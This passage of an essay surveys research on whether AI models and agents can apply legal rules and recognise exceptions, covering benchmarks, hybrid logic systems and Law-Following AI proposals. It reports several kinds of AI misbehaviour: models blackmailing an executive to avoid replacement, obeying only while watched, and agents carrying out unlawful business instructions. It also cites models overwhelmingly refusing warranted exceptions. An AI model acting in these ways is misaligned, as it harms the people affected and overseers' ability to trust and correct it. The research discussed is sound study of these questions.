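Machine-encoded rules still needed checking in work from 2026. In *PolicyKG* (2026), Mistral 7B, a small open model, sorted 443 rules from institutional policies into obligations, permissions and prohibitions with 87% accuracy. It mistook 22 of the 75 permissions for obligations, partly because "may" can express either a permission or a possibility. A much simpler statistical classifier reached 90% on the same rules. These errors are weak evidence about the largest models, but they matter for exceptions because many exceptions are permissions. In *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026), a language model turns provisions of European data protection law into draft rules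 in PROLEG, a Prolog-based language for legal rules. Lawyers then check that the drafts reflect the provisions, and PROLEG specialists check that they work as intended.

### Applying nested exceptions directly

One could also skip the encoding and ask a language model for the answer, given the legal text and the facts. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested this on 225 scenarios in four domains: two real requirements for British citizenship, an invented statute on spacecraft crews and an invented insurance policy for construction projects. The paper comes from Aethis, the company behind the rule engine it compares with the models, so the authors have a commercial interest in the result.

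The spacecraft statute requires crew members to have 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence (A), unless they are at least 60 years old (B). The age exemption does not apply to orbital missions (C). Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt in every case (D). A person therefore meets this requirement if

A or (B and not C) or D.

A pilot aged 59 with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies under exemption D, which does not depend on age. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rejected this pilot every time. It got 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right, and all seven errors were rejections of people who qualified. When the researchers ran those seven scenarios ten times each, it failed all 70 trials, so a majority vote over repeated answers would not have helped. Prompting the model to consider each exemption separately reduced the wrongful rejections to four but added 20 wrongful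 approvals.

In April, with the same prompt and model name, Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 right, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 68 in March, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68 in April. So three levels of exceptions were no longer too hard for the best models of that spring, which newer models have since replaced. The more lasting problem is that an office that tested a model in March could not assume it was using the same model in April.

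The researchers then wrote 20 harder insurance scenarios. Opus 4.7 answered 18 correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 19, or all 20 when set to reason before answering. In most of the errors, the models approved a claim that failed an early condition of the policy. They apparently did so because the building project was large enough for a later exception, though that exception applied only to claims that had met the early condition.

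The rule engine's perfect score is weak evidence of reliability because its own rules defined the correct answers. A fairer comparison in the same paper uses 949 cases from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks with answers written by others. Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts from each case, and the engine applied a rule to them. This combination got 95% right, compared with 92% for Sonnet 4.6 alone and 93% for Opus 4.7 alone. (GPT-5.4 did far worse, mainly because of the format of the prompt.) The advantage was larger on some tasks that combine several conditions. For example, when the task was to decide whether evidence counts as hearsay, the combination got 45 of 47 cases right and Sonnet 4.6 alone got 35.

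*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test from outside the company. It uses a set of American tax questions that comes with a human-written Prolog version of the statutes. The test compares models that read the statutes directly with hybrids, in which a model translates only the facts and the question into Prolog and a solver works out the answer.

Earlier results on these questions had mostly favoured direct reading, at least by the number of correct answers. In a 2025 study by Jurayj and colleagues, GPT-5 read the statutes directly and calculated the right tax in 76% of cases and a wrong one in 24%. When it wrote Prolog instead, it was right in 53% and wrong in 13%, and gave no answer in the rest because the program failed a check. When people had already encoded the statutes, it was right in 50% and wrong in only 2%. The best method depends on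 how much a wrong answer costs compared with sending the case to a human. Unlike GPT-5, o3 gave more right answers with Prolog than by direct reading, as well as fewer wrong ones.

Kordjamshidi and colleagues suspected that the models' training data had included the questions. They tested whether the models could pick out the original wording of each question from close paraphrases, and concluded that such exposure had inflated some scores. They then changed numbers in the statutes and cases, which can affect which rules apply. The hybrids handled these changes better than the models that read the law directly.

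I think this is good evidence that a solver applies rules more consistently than a language model does. It is weaker evidence for hybrids as a whole, because people had already encoded the statutes, which is the hardest part. The altered Prolog program also produced the answer key for the altered questions, so an answer that followed from a mistake in encoding a statute would have been marked correct.

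### Where the interpretation takes place

Whoever encodes a law decides in advance what its exceptions are and how they interact, and the program then applies that reading to every case. Simpson and colleagues point out that their engine applies its rules correctly, but if someone has missed a relevant provision or encoded it wrongly, it will give the same wrong answer every time. Their main safeguard is a set of test cases, written by experts in the field, that the rules must pass before anyone uses them.

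A language model that works from the text of the law interprets it afresh in each case. It may interpret an exception correctly for one applicant and wrongly for the next, and its interpretation may change when the developer updates the model. It can explain each answer, but there is no single set of rules that a lawyer could review before the first decision.

Some hybrid systems fall in between. In Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues' *LOGicalThought* (2025), a language model selects the relevant rules for each question, writes them as a small logic program in which exceptions override defaults, and then uses the program and its output to answer. On questions about exceptions, this improved accuracy by up to 5.5% over the strongest alternative, a smaller gain than on questions about negation or implication. A lawyer can inspect the program, but the model writes a new one for every question,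 so its interpretation of the rules can change from one question to the next. The system also deletes any line that doesn't run, which could remove an exception.

Governments that encode law also face the question of who chooses the interpretation. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand have experimented with law that machines can read or run. The OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026) warns that states may lose control over the legal logic behind their automated decisions if that logic is held in separate systems and depends on particular providers.

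The British Nationality Act does not say on what date an abandoned baby becomes a citizen. When Sergot and colleagues encoded the Act as a program, they chose the day the baby is found, because the day of birth may be unknown. They might have been wrong, but the choice is in one rule, so an official who disagrees can find it and change it for every abandoned baby.

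## Can an AI system told to obey the law handle exceptions that nobody listed?

An official who finds a bad rule in an encoded statute can correct it before the program reaches the next case. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as sending emails or paying bills, may have to act at once on a case that the rules' drafters did not foresee. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design such agents to refuse illegal actions even when their users ask for them. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which are just as loyal but break the law whenever that serves the user and they can expect to get away with it.

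Under the proposal, the law would treat AI agents as "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. Their duties would be about as broad as a human's. Since many crimes require intent, a court might infer it from an agent's instructions or its written reasoning. Alternatively, a court could consider only whether a reasonable person with the same information would have expected the harm.

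O'Keefe and colleagues want rigorous obedience to the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law, above all from agents that exercise government power. They are unsure which other laws an agent should have to follow. They also think an agent should sometimes be able to act in ways it predicts may be unlawful, partly because it is often hard to tell how a law applies and partly because legal systems need some disobedience to develop. If nobody ever broke a rule for a good reason, courts would have few occasions to decide whether to recognize an exception that nobody had listed.

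### Judging what the law requires

When the law is unclear, an agent could rely on its own reading of the legal materials. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that this might lead it to radically unorthodox conclusions. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would decide, because this ties its behaviour to a human authority. But some rules that bind governments are unlikely ever to reach a court. When making its prediction, the agent would also have to ignore any chance of winning by improper means, such as bribing the judge or hiding evidence.

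An agent that predicts court rulings could recognise an unlisted exception whenever it expects a court to do so. Prediction works less well for the first case of its kind. An agent managing Francis Palmer's estate in 1882 would have had to foresee Judge Earl's opinion seven years ahead. In many other states, an agent would have been right to predict that the murderer would inherit, since most American courts at first rejected *Riggs*.

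*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving AI systems the methods that lawyers use to interpret rules, such as keeping to the ordinary meaning of a text, asking what purpose it serves and comparing the case with precedents. Suppose someone asks a system to reveal who is behind some anonymous social media accounts, and its developer's instructions say only "respect privacy". The system could look at similar earlier cases and consider what the instruction was meant to achieve. The paper also mentions a rule that forbids judges to interpret statutes in ways that lead to absurd results, which would help the barber of Bologna.

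They say little about exceptions as such. They note that the law excuses some breaches on grounds of necessity, and that a self-driving car that obeyed every traffic law would clash with practices that lawmakers tacitly accept, such as speeding in a medical emergency. This is Lisa's case without a human driver. But they warn that letting AI systems choose which laws to follow could undermine the equal application of the law. They leave open how a system should tell a justified exception from selective obedience.

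They also leave open which country's law applies when an agent operates across borders. It could be the law where the developer, the user, the server or the affected person is located, and these laws may recognise different exceptions.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, objects that O'Keefe and colleagues do not settle whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that follows the letter may look for the nearest plan that the wording does not forbid, while one that follows the spirit must work out what the law is for, which takes moral and social judgement. Relying on that judgement brings back the widespread disagreement about values that led O'Keefe and colleagues to recommend law as a standard.

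The objection is serious for unlisted exceptions, because the statute's wording gives no guidance on them. Earl's appeal to an "upright and reasonable" lawmaker has the same problem. Still, what a statute is for is a narrower question than what is good, because its text, its history and earlier decisions limit the plausible answers.

Hernandez Delgado also worries about "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law only while it is being watched. She cites 2025 experiments by the AI company Anthropic that put 16 models in simulated companies. Every major model sometimes did serious harm, such as blackmailing an executive, to avoid being replaced or to pursue its assigned goal. Explicit prohibitions reduced this but did not eliminate it. Permission to recognise exceptions would give such an agent an excuse to disobey. O'Keefe and colleagues also see this difficulty, since someone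 has to be able to tell a good-faith reading of the law from a rationalisation.

### Two ways to get an exception wrong

An agent can apply a rule when it should make an exception (a missed exception), or avoid a rule by relying on an exception that no court would recognise (an invented exception).

Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to answer requests for patients' records, and the law allows release only with the patient's written consent. (Real data protection laws usually provide for emergencies, but this one doesn't.) A caller says she is a doctor in another city, where one of the clinic's patients has arrived unconscious, and she needs to know the patient's drug allergies. If her story is true, a court would probably excuse the release, so the agent would miss an exception by refusing. But she could be a stalker who made the story up, in which case the agent would be inventing an exception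 by releasing the record.

In a made-up example, 100 callers claim an emergency in a year, and half of them are genuine. If the agent believes anyone who knows the patient's date of birth, it might help 45 of the genuine callers and be deceived by 20 of the others. If it also requires written confirmation from the hospital, it might be deceived by only 2 but turn away 25 genuine callers. The stricter test would then cut invented exceptions from 20 to 2 but raise missed ones from 5 to 25.

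Which test is better depends on how much harm each error does. Let p be the probability that an exception is due, M the harm of missing it and I the harm of inventing one. Refusing does an average harm of pM, and releasing does an average harm of (1 − p)I. Releasing therefore does less harm when

p > I / (I + M).

If a death is 99 times as bad as a leaked record, the agent should release the record whenever the chance that the caller is genuine exceeds 1%. Impostors would soon learn this, and the clinic would hardly be protecting its records.

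Better information can reduce both errors. The agent could ring the hospital's switchboard and ask for the doctor by name. It could also release only the list of allergies, so that a mistake does less harm.

Even if the agent confirms that the caller's emergency is real, it may not know whether a court would recognise an exception. A principle broad enough to cover every unforeseen emergency, such as "saving lives outweighs consent", might also let a drug company claim every patient's records for research.

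### Do language models miss exceptions or invent them?

In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025), DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral compared how often people and language models refuse to make an exception to a policy. Without further training, GPT-4o (2024) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) overwhelmingly refused. Training on people's decisions and reasons brought both models closer to human judgement. For GPT-4o, this appeared to work better than training on the decisions alone.

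Versions of GPT-4o trained on a single scenario also moved closer to human judgement in scenarios they had not seen, though their refusal rates still differed from people's by 23.6% on average. The researchers checked whether the models had merely learned to refuse less often in every case, and rejected that explanation. A model that had learned only this would miss fewer exceptions but also make unwarranted ones. However, the researchers judged the models by what people would do under a policy, and a court might not agree with those people.

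In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Four versions of the case varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions. The judges were more easily swayed by "legally irrelevant" factors, which may show either their fallibility or their superior wisdom, according to a Washington Post article excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*.

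Both readings of GPT-4o's consistency are possible because a new exception often begins with a fact that existing law treats as irrelevant. Before 1974, for example, an employer's malice was irrelevant to the dismissal of a worker like Olga Monge. A judge who follows only precedent will seldom invent an exception but may also fail to create one when it is needed. One simulated appeal is not enough to tell whether GPT-4o's consistency reflects proper restraint or a failure to create needed exceptions.

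A model might also miss exceptions because it treats a default as a strict rule. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested 28 models from 2023 and 2024 on generalisations that allow exceptions, such as "dogs have tails". If David is a dog, one may reasonably infer that he has a tail, but this does not follow deductively.

On questions of this form, the models correctly accepted the reasonable inference 80% of the time on average. When asked whether the conclusion followed *deductively*, they correctly said no only 25% of the time. They may have read "dogs" as "all dogs" or missed the difference between the two questions, and some may just have tended to say yes. They did much better when the premises included the exception. When told that David has no tail, models avoided the default conclusion in 87% of cases on average.

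In a real case, the exception often comes to light after the agent has reached a conclusion. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested nine models on this in 900 conversations. Each conversation begins with default rules about things with made-up names, so the models cannot rely on remembered facts. The model then receives one new fact at a time and must say whether a conclusion still holds.

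When a new fact defeated a conclusion that GPT-5.1 had accepted from default rules, the model gave the correct new answer only 3.5% of the time. GPT-5-mini recognised that 95% of such facts weakened the conclusion, but it correctly changed its answer in only 20% of cases.

Other results were much better. Qwen3-32B, an open model, was 67 percentage points less accurate on facts that defeated its conclusion than on facts that supported it, but this gap fell to 1 point when the model was set to reason at length before answering. GPT-5.1's gap was 94 points on default rules but 25 on problems about categories and their subcategories. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.1, so its score is a poor guide to today's best agents. The more durable finding is that a model can identify an exception and still not act on it.

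The conversations also listed every exception. An agent that ignores an exception it has just read about is unlikely to find an unlisted one reliably. But real cases offer clues that made-up words do not. For example, a model can recognize that an unconscious patient is in danger without a rule to that effect.

### When an ordinary instruction becomes unlawful

An agent also has to notice when the law overrides an instruction from the business using it. The Aithos Foundation published a test of this, LARA, in May 2026. LARA places models in a simulated business where they can send emails, change customer records and make phone calls. Each of the ten scenarios contains an instruction that could be harmless elsewhere but in context requires the agent to break the EU's AI Act or its data protection law. In one, an agent selling premium packages can exploit an elderly customer's confusion about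 a routine notification.

Eighteen models obeyed the law in 14% to 56% of runs. In a follow-up, *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*, the foundation told the models which country's law applied, gave them the text of the law and described the specific breaches to avoid. Average compliance rose from 31% to 44%, and the best model reached about 70%.

A reader of the follow-up objected that the business itself had ordered the unlawful act, so the agents were choosing between two conflicting instructions, not breaking the law on their own initiative. This is a fair correction to the title and narrows the result, but the result is still a concern. As another reader replied, a company's legal department may well tell an agent to obey the law while its marketing department tells it to do something illegal.

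The foundation also checked whether the models broke their developers' usage policies in the original runs. AI judges found violations in 2% of runs for Claude Opus 4.8 and 79% for Grok 4.3, but a lawyer did not correct these scores as one had corrected the legal results. The low figure for Opus 4.8 suggests that poor compliance is avoidable.

LARA doesn't measure whether a model misses exceptions to the law, because the right answer in every scenario is to refuse. An agent that refused every request would score 100%. Hernandez Delgado proposes a benchmark that would also count refusals of lawful requests. To test unlisted exceptions, it would need pairs of similar cases in which a court went beyond the text in one but declined to in the other. None of the experiments above uses such pairs, so they don't measure how often a model agrees with courts about when to go beyond the text.

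### Who may recognise an exception

If the clinic's agent followed the text strictly, it would refuse every caller without written consent. Impostors would gain nothing from a good story, and a lawyer could check the agent's behaviour in advance. Schauer's point that a legal system may accept some bad results for the sake of predictability supports this design. But the unconscious patient may die, and, as Hernandez Delgado warns, the agent remains free to exploit whatever the wording fails to forbid. None of the authors discussed here proposes strict reading for all laws, and even O'Keefe and colleagues would allow some legal risk.

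Another design permits exceptions only on listed grounds, such as an emergency that a hospital has confirmed. This too is an inference from the debate, not a proposal by these authors. It saves the patient in the example and remains easy to check, although models still make some mistakes with nested exceptions. But narrow grounds will fail to cover some emergency that nobody imagined. A general ground such as "necessity" covers more, but someone then has to decide whether the drug company's research is necessary, which is the kind of judgement the list was meant to avoid.

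The agent could instead argue for an exception and let a person decide. It would state the rule, the facts that make the case unusual, its reason for departing from the rule, and anything that might defeat its argument. Several authors propose parts of this. O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to be able to consult lawyers in hard cases. Kolt and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems to justify high-stakes decisions, and point out that the law sometimes obliges human agents to ask for clarification. Hernandez Delgado suggests training models to seek authorisation when uncertain. Combining these into a procedure for unlisted exceptions goes a step further, but it follows naturally from the formal models of argument.

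This design leaves the power that Earl and Gray disputed with a person, and it creates a record that others can review. But the person may take too long, or may approve whatever the agent recommends. The person also should not benefit from the exception, since in LARA the unlawful instructions came from the business itself. And the clinic must decide whether the agent refuses or allows the release if nobody answers. Refusing by default puts the burden of proof on the caller, while allowing it puts the burden on whoever would protect the patient's privacy.

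A less obvious weakness of this design is that an agent won't ask about an exception it doesn't suspect. The untrained models' refusals in DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral's experiment are therefore a problem here too, even though the agent would no longer make the final decision.

Finally, the agent could decide for itself. This is the fastest design, which matters when a patient is unconscious. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss letting an agent use its own legal judgement, but they do not endorse it without limits. Kolt and colleagues add that AI systems that never contest an established reading of the law might create even harder problems than systems that sometimes do.

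The main objection is that an agent's exception might apply to thousands of people before anyone examined it. When Judge Lampron created an exception for Olga Monge, he gave his reasons in public, and a later court narrowed the exception. O'Keefe and colleagues fear that a single judge's mistaken ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once, and a mistake in one widely used model could do the same. If an agent had to report each exception immediately, people could correct later decisions, but they could not make a leaked record private again.

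Schauer's point also implies that a legal system could make this choice differently for different rules, and give different people the power to recognise exceptions in different areas. The clinic's agent might then tell a hospital about a patient's allergies once it had confirmed the emergency, ask a doctor before releasing anything more, and refuse the drug company outright.
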